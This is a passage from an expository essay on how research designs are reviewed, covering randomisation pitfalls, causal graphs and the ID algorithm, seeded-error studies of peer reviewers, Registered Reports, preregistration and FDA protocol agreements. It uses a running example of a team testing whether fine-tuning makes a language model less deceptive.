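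Chance can still produce unequal groups. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* repeats the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's example of a two-patient trial in which a coin toss decides who is treated. If the treated patient does better, nobody can tell whether the treatment or the patient made the difference. If four of the grower's 40 plants are unusually vigorous, all four will end up in the same group about 11% of the time. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* reports Greenland's answer, that larger groups make severe confounding as unlikely as one likes. Senn (2011), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, rejects as a myth the idea that valid inference needs balanced groups. A correctly calculated margin of error already allows for chance imbalance, so an unlucky draw calls for caution about the result but is not a flaw in the design.

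The guarantee covers only what the team assigns at random. If the honesty team made ten copies of its model and chose five at random to receive the honesty dialogues, those five would still get extra training along with the honest content, and randomising could not separate the effects of the two.

Researchers can also undo randomisation by excluding participants after assignment. Bulbulia describes eight ways in which a randomised experiment can still mislead, including one that looks like good practice: dropping anyone who fails an attention check. In the example, participants read a claim from either a scientific or a religious authority and rate the source's credibility. If the scientific version is more interesting, and altruistic people both pay more attention and give higher ratings, the check removes more of the less altruistic people from the religious group than from the scientific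 one. The remaining groups then differ in altruism, even though assignment was random. Researchers can avoid this by measuring attention before they assign anyone.

Randomisation has no effect on measurement either. In another of Bulbulia's examples, participants guess which answer the investigators would like and adjust their ratings, so the two groups report different opinions when their actual opinions do not differ. A reviewer can see that a plan calls for random assignment and no later exclusions, but cannot tell from it whether the ratings will be honest or whether the staff will follow the shuffled list.

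### Deciding from a causal graph

Researchers who cannot assign a treatment at random may still be able to certify that they can answer their question from their data, if they first draw a causal graph of what they think causes what. In this graph, a single-headed arrow stands for a direct influence and a double-headed arrow for a hidden common cause. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it, meaning that the effect is the same in any two worlds that fit the graph and produce that distribution.

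Suppose that a growers' association surveys farms that chose for themselves whether to use the fertiliser. Good harvests occurred on 76% of the farms that used it and 34% of those that did not, a difference of 42 percentage points. But diligent growers use it more often and get better harvests for other reasons too, and the survey has no measure of diligence. It did record whether the plants' leaves were high in nitrogen. The association assumes that the fertiliser affects the harvest only through leaf nitrogen, and that diligence affects nitrogen only through the use of fertiliser. Under those assumptions it can work out the effect in three steps:

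1. High nitrogen occurred on 80% of the farms with fertiliser and 20% of the farms without. Nothing else in the graph connects the two, so fertiliser raises the chance of high nitrogen by 60 points.
2. Among farms that made the same choice about fertiliser, those with high nitrogen had good harvests 20 points more often. Comparing only such farms removes the influence of diligence, so this difference is the effect of nitrogen.
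3. Fertiliser therefore raises the chance of a good harvest by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points. Diligence accounts for the other 30.

For larger graphs, the ID algorithm automates this reasoning. It discards variables that cannot affect the outcome, splits the rest into groups connected by hidden common causes, solves each group separately and combines the answers into a formula. When no formula exists, it returns a "hedge", a part of the graph that proves the effect is not identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, explain that a hedge is conclusive because it allows two models to fit the same graph and produce the same observed data but give different values for the effect. If the association had not recorded nitrogen, the fertiliser might account for all 42 points or none of them, and the survey data would look the same.

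The algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves the same about computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rules for deriving such formulas by hand. The algorithm is also fast. A bound derived in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) implies that an identifiable effect in a graph of ten variables takes at most 102 calls of the procedure. Once someone has supplied the graph, certifying that an effect is identifiable is therefore about as easy as showing that it is not.

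Supplying the graph is the hard part. Bashir and colleagues stress that causal inference depends on assumptions that the data alone cannot prove, and that leaving out an arrow is as much an assumption as drawing one. Their field, dentistry, has disputes over which arrows to draw. Poor cleaning contributes to gum disease, but gum disease may also make teeth harder to clean. If diligent growers also spread compost, which raises leaf nitrogen, the answer of 12 points is wrong. The algorithm would return a hedge if the graph included that influence, but if the graph omits it, the algorithm gives the same formula as before, without warning. Matthay and Glymour (2020), in *A Graphical Catalog of Threats to Validity*, likewise consider such graphs most useful when they correctly show how the data arose.

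The algorithm also assumes that the survey recorded good harvests accurately, even if growers exaggerated. It assumes that the researchers know the true percentages, which a survey of 50 farms would give only roughly. It cannot detect whether the interviewers visited the farms on their list. A reviewer who knows farming still has to check all of this, although a graph makes the assumptions explicit enough to dispute one by one.

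### Good enough for one decision

Funders and research managers could reply that a design only has to be good enough for the decision they face, so they don't need a guarantee against every flaw and can ignore flaws that would not change that decision. Similarly, the FDA holds back a later-stage trial on scientific grounds only if the design is clearly deficient.

This reply is convincing for cheap experiments. When a false rejection is much worse than a false approval, the manager may need only a 10% chance that a design is sound to approve it, and an average design in the example above has a 30% chance before review. A review can still change the decision, because a flag lowers the chance to 7%, but the manager can approve a design after a clean review without believing that the review proves much.

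For a large trial of a risky drug, where the bar may be 90%, approval would take four clean reviews from fully independent reviewers. If the reviewers share the blind spot described above, no number of clean reviews is enough. The funder would then have to get the remaining assurance from another source, such as random assignment or a pilot study that tests whether the measure works.

"Good enough for this decision" also assumes that only one decision depends on the result. The yoga trial may be good enough for a health service considering whether to offer classes, but a textbook could later cite it as evidence of what yoga does to the mind. The manager also needs an estimate of soundness, and a reviewer who bases it on a check for known flaws leaves out the unknown ones. Records of how often approved designs later proved faulty would include some of the unknown flaws, but only those discovered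 since.

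## How many flaws expert reviewers find

The reviewer who caught 60% of flawed designs in the last section was hypothetical. To measure a real catch rate, researchers need papers with known flaws, and the simplest way to get them is to add the flaws themselves. In a seeded-error study, they insert errors into a paper, send it to a journal's reviewers and count how many of the errors each one reports. This lets them check reviewers against a known list of errors rather than only against each other. They learn much less about false alarms, because an objection that isn't on the list may be mistaken or may identify a real flaw in the original paper.

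### Planted errors in medical papers

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report a large study of this kind at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose trials that compared ways of organising clinical work so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. About half of the reviewers they considered agreed to take part. These volunteers knew that the papers belonged to a study, had three weeks for each review, and were not paid.

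*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, covers 607 reviewers. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one of the five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). The slight rise in major errors found may be due to dropout rather than improvement. Reviewers who left the study after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a stronger group.

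Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Missing it is serious, because a reviewer who believes the assignment was random will also believe it ruled out a whole class of confounds. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, possibly because every trial report has to describe its randomisation, so reviewers know where to look, while problems of context have no fixed place in the report.

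The researchers considered all three papers bad enough to reject. On the first, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later left. Most reviewers reached the right verdict even though the average reviewer missed more than two thirds of the major errors. The paper had nine such errors, and finding any one of them could give a reviewer a reason to reject it. The verdict is much less reliable if a design has only one serious flaw and a reviewer catches it at the average rate of 29%. In the earlier example, where 30 of every 100 designs were sound, a clean review from this reviewer would raise the probability of soundness from 30% to only 35%, instead of 49%.

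Before the second paper, one group of reviewers attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received nothing. The trained groups then found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper.

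Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, against 76% of the untrained reviewers. But every paper in the study deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had only become harsher would have done just as well. Without a sound paper, the researchers could not tell whether training also increased false rejections.

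Two earlier experiments gave similar results. In one, Fiona Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. The study appears in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) and came out in full the next year.

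For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine-drug trial and put ten major and thirteen minor errors in it. About 200 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal read it. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Two thirds of the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

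Some of the reviewers in these studies may have seen more flaws than they reported. One reviewer who received the paper with eight errors later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that they had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal there were others and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who are sure of a fatal flaw to explain it and stop. But stopping early can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who ask for revisions have every reason to list all the problems they can see, yet in Baxt's study they found fewer errors than reviewers who rejected the paper. In the *BMJ* study, reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors than those who did.

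Reviewers do not seem to find real errors much more reliably than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *Statistical reviewing for medical journals* lists 13 surveys of medical papers, from 1966 to 1996, in which the share of papers with acceptable statistics ranged from 10% to 61%. Few of those surveys examined design, except in clinical trials. The paper suggests that one reason may be that analysis is easier to assess.

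### What several reviewers find together

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which should help if the reviewers notice different things. If each catches any given error with probability *p*, and their catches are independent, then *k* reviewers together find a share of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

of the errors. With the *BMJ* rate of 2.58 out of nine, *p* is about 0.29, and three reviewers would find 5.7 of the nine major errors between them. The chance that the three would find all nine is under 2%.

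Even this is too optimistic, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that three of the nine are easy, with a 60% chance that a reviewer catches each, and six are hard, with a 13% chance. One reviewer still finds 2.58 on average, but additional reviewers add less than before.

| Reviewers | Major errors found, all equally visible | Major errors found, three easy and six hard |
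|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

A panel of five reviewers almost always finds the three easy errors but only half of the hard ones. The last column assumes that reviewers miss hard errors independently, so a panel whose reviewers tend to miss the same ones will find fewer than the table shows.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they catch. Houghton gives the standard deviation of reviewers' scores on the first *BMJ* paper as 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had been equally likely to catch each error, independently of the other errors. Some reviewers were evidently more skilled or took more trouble than others. This doesn't change what a randomly chosen panel finds on average, but it makes the result depend more on who is on the panel.

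Low catch rates can make reviewers appear to disagree even when they are all correct. Under the assumptions in the table, two reviewers would each report between two and three errors, but only about one error would appear in both reports.

### How far reviewers agree about plans

Grant applications are the closest thing to a large body of reviewed plans, because reviewers read them before the applicants have done most of the work. Nobody plants errors in these proposals, so researchers usually measure how closely reviewers' scores agree. For journal papers, *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings was 0.34. It reports that studies of grant review have reached similar conclusions.

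A funder can get a steadier score by averaging several reviewers. If *r* is the correlation between two single reviewers, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* reviewers is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.34 between individual reviewers' ratings, the average ratings of two three-person panels would correlate at about 0.61. A funder would need eight reviewers per proposal to raise that correlation to 0.8.

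Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They recruited 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Two ratings of the same application were on average no more alike than ratings of two different applications, and the reviewers did not agree in their written comments either. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so few were obviously bad. Reviewers would probably agree more about a full set of applications, but a funder that cannot afford all the good ones has to choose among applications much like these.

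Disagreement between reviewers is weaker evidence that they overlook flaws than a failure to find planted errors is. Grant scores depend on the importance of the question and the applicant's record as well as the soundness of the design, so two reviewers who agree about every flaw may still give different scores because only one of them thinks the question is important. High agreement would not be strong evidence that reviewers find most flaws either, since they may all miss the same ones.

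### Attempts to make reviewers better

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 22 randomised trials at biomedical journals. Neither training reviewers nor hiding authors' identities improved the quality of reviewers' reports. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts, but checklists did not.

Telling reviewers that their names would be revealed improved their reports slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but it also lowered the odds that they would recommend rejection by 44%. If half of anonymous reviewers would have rejected a paper, only about 36% of named ones would. Colleagues in a lab may also be more lenient if they are asked to criticise each other's plans openly.

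In most of these trials, editors rated how constructive and well supported a reviewer's report was, or assessors rated how clearly the final manuscript described the research. These ratings don't measure how many flaws the reviewer found. One widely used manuscript scale deliberately excludes the quality of the research itself, so a reviewer could get much better at spotting confounds without affecting the score.

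A more recent synthesis, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten trials up to April 2022. In the only one that measured error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane considers this difference slight and rates the evidence as low-certainty. The trial had 418 reviewers and its numbers match those for the third *BMJ* paper, so it is almost certainly the same experiment. In two small trials of grant reviewers, a video course (75 participants) and individual feedback on scoring (41 participants) had little or no measurable effect on how much reviewers agreed, though trials this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

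Longer education may do more, since judging a design may take expertise that a one-day workshop cannot supply. In another study at the Peer Review Congress, editors assessed 286 pairs of reviews and rated reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The training may not be the cause, because people who choose it may differ in other ways.

### From finished papers to plans

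The error counts come from unpaid volunteers who read finished medical papers. Some of the conditions for reviewing a plan are different in ways that should make flaws easier to find. A research manager who will pay for the experiment has a stronger reason to look hard than a volunteer. A plan's reviewer is often a specialist in its subject, which should help most with the errors of context that the *BMJ* reviewers missed. The reviewer can also ask the team questions, and can keep looking after finding a serious flaw because the team can still fix the rest.

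In a survey of clinical journals presented at the Peer Review Congress, only 33% of review forms included important criteria for study design, and only 7% covered the assessment of measurements. Reviewers tend to answer the questions on the form, so a reviewer asked only to judge the design would probably catch more measure mismatches.

Reviewers who see only a plan could find more or fewer flaws than those who also see results. Results can expose a flaw, as when two supposedly random groups turn out to differ greatly in age. But results also distort judgement. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues that EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises, 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave the identical methods a higher score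 in the version with a positive one. Results cannot sway someone reviewing a plan, but that reviewer may still be lenient if the hypothesis sounds plausible.

The artificial setting probably doesn't matter much. Schroter and colleagues point out that people who know they are in a study may make more or less effort. But in Godlee's experiment, one group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the study, and performed no differently from the rest.

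Other features of these studies probably make reviewers look better than they are. The *BMJ* reviewers had volunteered, and the least successful were the most likely to drop out. Nine major errors is far more than a paper usually has, and some reviewers searched harder because they realised that someone had tampered with the text. A flaw in a plan may also be missing from the text, because a plan can leave out details that a finished paper would have to report. Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so the catch rate for all flaws, including kinds nobody in the field has recognised yet, must be lower than the rate for planted ones.

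## Peer review before data collection

The reviewers who found less than a third of the planted errors were reading finished papers, so even if they noticed a missing control, it was too late to add one. In a Registered Report, reviewers read the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished article whatever the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the idea to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research by its procedures alone. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* used a version of the format from 1976 to 1992, but the rest of science did not notice. *Cortex* and two psychology journals introduced the modern version in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

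### From plan to published article

To publish its experiment in this way, the honesty team would first write a Stage 1 manuscript, which contains an introduction, methods and planned analyses, but no results except those of any pilot study. The team could send this to a journal or to PCI Registered Reports, a free service that reviews such plans independently of journals. Some journals have agreed to publish whatever the service approves without further review. An editor checks that the plan comes close to the required standard and then sends it to reviewers, who judge it on five criteria.

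| What the reviewers judge | A possible objection to the honesty plan |
|---|---|
| Is the question valid and precise enough to answer? | "Deceive less" could mean lying less often or misleading fewer people |
| Are the hypotheses coherent and plausible? | The team gives no reason why example dialogues should change what a model does under pressure |
| Are the methods, sample size and analysis sound and feasible? | Extra training is a confound, and 20 prompts are too few |
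| Is there enough detail to repeat the study and to prevent undisclosed changes? | The team does not specify how it will divide the prompts between the models |
| Are there checks that would show whether the data can answer the question? | No deceptive model shows that the test can detect deception |

The circular use of the classifier also falls under the third criterion, but the reviewers would have to notice it themselves.

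The checks in the last row must not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. PCI Registered Reports' example of a positive control is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found none here, nobody could have trusted them to show that another planet was lifeless.

A team that tests a hypothesis must also fill in a table that links each question to its sample, its analysis and the conclusion the team will draw from each possible outcome. The honesty team would have to state what it would conclude if the fine-tuned model gave one fewer deceptive answer out of 20, and might realise before any reviewer did that it could conclude very little. PCI Registered Reports tells researchers to base their sample size on the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because published estimates tend to be too high. The team should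 therefore not plan around the largest published gain in honesty.

PCI Registered Reports tells its reviewers to ignore the importance and novelty of the question, so they judge little besides soundness. Other journals ask reviewers to judge both importance and soundness. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), for example, puts the importance of the question first on its list for reviewers, so a rejection there may mean only that the reviewers found the question unimportant.

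The team revises the plan in response to the reviews, usually more than once. When the editor is satisfied, they grant the plan in-principle acceptance, the promise to publish. PCI Registered Reports deposits the accepted plan in a public repository, where it can stay private until the team submits its results. The team can then begin collecting data.

If something unexpected happens, such as a developer withdrawing the model halfway through, the team must consult the editor before it finishes collecting data. The editor can allow a small change, but a large one sends the plan back to Stage 1. The team can also withdraw, but PCI Registered Reports then publishes the plan and the reason for the withdrawal, so the team cannot hide an unwelcome result.

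Stage 2 is a much narrower review of the finished article. The reviewers check that the team followed the plan, that the data passed the agreed checks, that any unplanned analyses are sound and labelled as such, and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. They cannot reopen the question or the methods, and Chambers and Tzavella note that editors cannot reject the article over new concerns about either. This protects the team from reviewers who find fault with a method only when they dislike its results, but it also means that a flaw everyone missed at Stage 1 cannot block publication. For example, if the Stage 1 reviewers did not know that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more truthful, and a Stage 2 reviewer did, the journal would still publish the experiment, and the later reviewer could insist only on a more modest conclusion.

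### Preregistration

Preregistration also involves writing a plan before collecting data, but nobody has to review it. Researchers deposit a dated copy in a registry, and readers can later compare it with the published article. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers make many seemingly arbitrary choices when they collect and analyse data. If they make those choices to get statistically significant results, they publish more false positives and exaggerate the effects they find. Preregistration is meant to address this problem by making such choices easier to detect.

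A registry would accept the honesty plan with all four flaws. Preregistration would stop the team from switching classifiers after seeing the answers to make the results look better, but the original classifier would still reward style.

Registration is routine in medicine. A 1997 US law required it for some trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have made it a condition of publication. Some journals also review and publish trial protocols, but don't promise to publish the results. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, considers Registered Reports the strongest protection against bias because researchers have to fix their hypotheses, methods and analyses in advance, and can later make only minor changes with the editor's approval.

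### What a lower share of positive results shows

A Registered Report might improve research in two separate ways. The journal's promise to publish whatever the results removes publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Reviewers might also improve the design. Only the second effect is evidence about design review, because a journal could remove publication bias by accepting plans at random, as long as it published all the results.

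The best-known evidence on the first effect comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021), which compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella cite another analysis that found null results for about 60% of 296 hypotheses in 127 Registered Reports from several fields.

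Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses in a group of studies are true, that each study has power *w*, and that a false hypothesis produces a positive result with probability α. If researchers publish everything, the share of positive results will be

*tw* + (1 − *t*)α.

For 96% of studies to report positive results, studies would need about 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. Few fields come close to that, so many negative results from ordinary studies must have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones during analysis.

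We can infer much less about design from the figure for Registered Reports. With α at 5%, 44% of results would be positive if the studies had 90% power and 46% of the hypotheses were true, but also if the studies had only 50% power and 87% of the hypotheses were true. The first group of studies is much better designed, but the share of positive findings in the published results would be the same.

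The promise to publish may not explain the whole difference either. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that researchers may use the format for riskier hypotheses, knowing that the journal will publish the article whatever the results. The format may also attract researchers who would have reported their results honestly anyway.

Some of the correction may come from committing to a plan, with or without reviewers. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications (including Registered Reports) and 79% of the others. The median effect was less than half as large in the preregistered group (0.16 against 0.36). Within that group, average effects were similar in Registered Reports (0.18) and in studies that were only preregistered (0.22).

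### Evidence on the quality of the designs

To find out whether Registered Reports are better designed, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate published papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes how the team compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers. About half of the ordinary papers shared a lead author with a Registered Report, and the rest covered a similar topic and appeared in the same journal at about the same time. Each rater read one paper of each kind, in random order.

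The raters first saw only the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods of the paper's last study, and scored these on eight criteria, including the rigour of the methods. They then read the results and discussion, scored seven more criteria, and gave four overall ratings. The scores on the first eight criteria are the most useful here because the raters gave them without knowing the results.

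Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. On a scale from −4 to +4, where zero meant no difference between the two kinds of paper, the advantage was 0.99 for the rigour of the methods and 0.13 for novelty, which was small enough to be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the format improves methods in particular, since raters who simply liked Registered Reports would presumably have scored them higher on novelty too. According to Chambers and Tzavella, the results also held among raters who were neutral or sceptical about the format.

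Careful researchers may be more likely to choose Registered Reports, and might have designed good experiments anyway. Comparing papers by the same lead author partly addresses this, because a careful person is presumably careful in both formats. But the same person may be more careful with some projects than with others, and may choose Registered Reports for a study that is simple to specify or already well planned. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because nobody randomly assigned the studies to the two formats.

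Raters may also have mistaken detail for rigour. PCI Registered Reports expects methods sections to be much longer and more detailed than in an ordinary article. A rater who reads three pages on how the team will exclude participants may give a high score for rigour even if the exclusions introduce a bias. And because the ratings are expert opinions, they don't account for any confound the raters missed.

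Even if the designs really are better, the reviewers may not have improved them. Journals reject some plans, so the published ones could be better because the worst were filtered out. That would still be good news for a funder, since it would mean that reviewers can tell good designs from bad. But researchers may also plan more carefully because they know that someone will read the plan, or because they have to fill in a table. In that case, the reviewer's expertise might add little.

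A better test of the reviewers would be to show raters the plan the team first submitted and the version the journal accepted, without telling them which was which. This would hold the team and the question constant. PCI Registered Reports publishes its reviews of the plans it recommends, so researchers could also check which changes the reviewers had asked for.

In Cardiff University's *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, a survey of people who had used PCI Registered Reports, 4 of 34 authors felt at least somewhat coerced into changes they considered invalid or unnecessary. All 34 thought the editor had been right to accept their plan, but authors who have just been promised publication are unlikely to be very critical.

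Reviewers also sometimes accept plans that don't meet the format's standards. Many Registered Reports contain too little information for a reader to identify the exact hypotheses being tested. Reviewers can spot this problem by reading the plan, without knowing about hidden confounds.

### The randomised trial

A randomised trial could address the objection about careful authors. Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal* and listed better research methods as a benefit separate from removing publication bias. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* records a $750,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, running from September 2022 to August 2026.

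The Center for Open Science has used the grant for two projects. The Center's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes the first, in which researchers who want early access to a large international survey on wellbeing agree to be randomly assigned either to preregister their analysis or to submit it as a Registered Report. Because both groups commit to a plan, the comparison should reveal more about the effect of review than a comparison with ordinary papers would, but it still mixes that effect with the effect of a promise to publish. The organisers designed the survey's questions and chose its participants beforehand, so reviewers can improve only the analysis.

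Two further difficulties are that researchers may abandon their randomly assigned format, and that those assigned to a Registered Report may obtain the data before a journal accepts their plan. The trial is mainly about researchers' experiences and how long the process takes. The Center does not appear to have reported any results so far.

The second project is further from the original question. Haber, Errington and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, explain that journal experiments are hard to run because of logistics, ethics, the number of manuscripts needed and a preference for existing practice. They introduced a smaller change called Registered Revisions. When reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses, the authors write a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves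 the plan.

*The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a pilot with seven journals. By the end of May 2025, the organisers had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had reached a final decision. The main outcome is the time from submission to decision, so even a full trial would measure the speed of publication more than the quality of designs. The original experiment would also be over before anyone reviewed it.

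Soderberg and colleagues' ratings are therefore still the better of the two kinds of evidence that the format improves designs. They suggest that Registered Reports are probably better designed than similar papers, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the reviewers.

### Rounds, months and hours

This review usually takes more than one round. Of 36 authors who answered Cardiff's question about Stage 1 at PCI Registered Reports, 5 had gone through one round, 16 through two, 7 through three and 5 through four. One author had needed seven rounds and another eight. Most plans had two or three reviewers. Cardiff University's *Registered Reports* page for *Royal Society Open Science* reports a similar pattern, with two rounds for 8 of 15 authors.

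Of 20 reviewers at PCI Registered Reports, 18 had spent several hours on their review and two had spent several days. If two reviewers each spend four hours on the first round and two hours on the second, the plan takes 12 hours of expert time, not counting the editor's work and the team's revisions. The reported times come from small groups of volunteers, and 17 of the 20 reviewers had worked for PCI Registered Reports, so less experienced reviewers might take longer.

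Delay is often a bigger problem than effort. The first round at PCI Registered Reports usually takes four to eight weeks, and revision and further review can extend the wait to several months. A researcher on a one-year contract may not have that long. Clinical researchers can also be delayed when a journal and an ethics board each want to approve a fixed protocol, since either may ask for changes that the other then has to approve. Even so, the format does not seem to deter junior researchers. Chambers and Tzavella found that 77% of 141 submissions to four journals had a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher as first author.

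An ordinary article would take some of this time too, since it also needs reviewers and may have to be submitted to several journals, whereas a team with in-principle acceptance already has a publisher. The Center for Open Science thinks that this could shorten the whole process but says it lacks strong evidence. Either way, the team has to wait before collecting data, which is especially a problem if its next experiment depends on the result of this one.

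PCI Registered Reports offers scheduled review to shorten the first wait. The team first submits a one-page summary. An editor checks it, finds reviewers and books them for a particular week, at least six weeks ahead. The team writes the full plan in the meantime, and the reviewers read it during the booked week.

Suppose the plan takes six weeks to write. Under standard review, the team would receive its first reviews 10 to 14 weeks after it started writing. With scheduled review, it could have them after about seven weeks, plus the time the editor needs to check the summary and find reviewers. Scheduled review saves time because two jobs are done at once, so the reviewers don't have to work faster or read less carefully. Later rounds take as long as before, and holiday closures can still cause delays. PCI Registered Reports accepted no new or revised plans between 1 December 2024 and 12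 January 2025, according to its *End of year closure*.

Reviewers can also work much faster when they think the subject is urgent. In 2020, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists who were willing to review plans for COVID-19 research within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request. Journals in the scheme aimed to finish the first round of review in seven days.

Combining reviews that would otherwise happen one after the other also saves time. Some funders and journals assess the same plan together, so a successful team gets its funding and a promise of publication at the same time. Reviewers can also influence the design before the budget is fixed. Funding usually comes first, and the team may then be unable to afford a change that a journal reviewer requests, such as doubling the number of participants.

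### Agreement from a regulator

Drug companies can get a different kind of advance agreement from the FDA. Under a procedure called Special Protocol Assessment, which the US Congress wrote into law in 1997, a company submits the protocol of a planned trial along with specific questions about the design. This is typically a Phase 3 trial on which the company will base its application to sell the drug. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it does not agree to the design, the company can revise it and ask again, or run the trial anyway and hope the results persuade the agency.

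An agreement covers only the critical parts of the design that the FDA has accepted in writing, such as who can take part, the dose, the main outcome and the planned analysis. The FDA commits to treating those parts as adequate when it reviews the application, but it does not promise approval, which still depends on what the trial shows about benefits and harms.

After the trial has started, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the responsible FDA division can decide that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, has emerged since the trial began. The director must explain the decision in writing and offer the company a meeting. Under FDA guidance, the agreement also no longer binds the agency if the company departs from the protocol or if the information it supplied turns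 out to be false or incomplete.

The drug company Amarin lost an agreement in this way. The FDA had accepted the design of ANCHOR, a trial of the company's purified fish oil, Vascepa, in people already taking statins. The main outcome was the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and Vascepa lowered it. In October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement because trials of other drugs had since cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks and strokes. The agency no longer believed that ANCHOR's result showed a benefit to patients. This possible measure mismatch became serious only when evidence from outside the trial arrived.

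A journal that had accepted ANCHOR as a Registered Report would still have had to publish it, and its reviewers could have asked only that the conclusions be limited to triglycerides. That rule is reasonable for a journal because an accurate article about triglycerides does little harm. The FDA had to decide whether a company could promote a drug to a large group of patients, so it kept the option to withdraw its approval of a design if the experts who had approved it later learned something new.

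A larger trial, REDUCE-IT, later counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly. In 2018 it reported 25% fewer of them among patients taking Vascepa. Critics objected to the placebo because it contained mineral oil, which may have harmed the patients who took it and made the drug look better than it was.

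## What checklists can and cannot check

Reviewers of a Registered Report judge whether its methods are sound, but they mostly have to decide for themselves which features to examine. A checklist divides that judgement into smaller questions that a reviewer can answer separately, such as how the team chose its sample size and who will know which patient gets which treatment. Experts have already decided which questions belong on the list, which is the difficult part.

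*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to SPIRIT, a list of 34 items that the protocol of a randomised trial should cover. A panel of 317 people, including 198 statisticians, methodologists and epidemiologists, rated the proposed changes, and 30 experts then discussed them at a two-day meeting. Reviewers can use the list even if they lack the expertise to write it.

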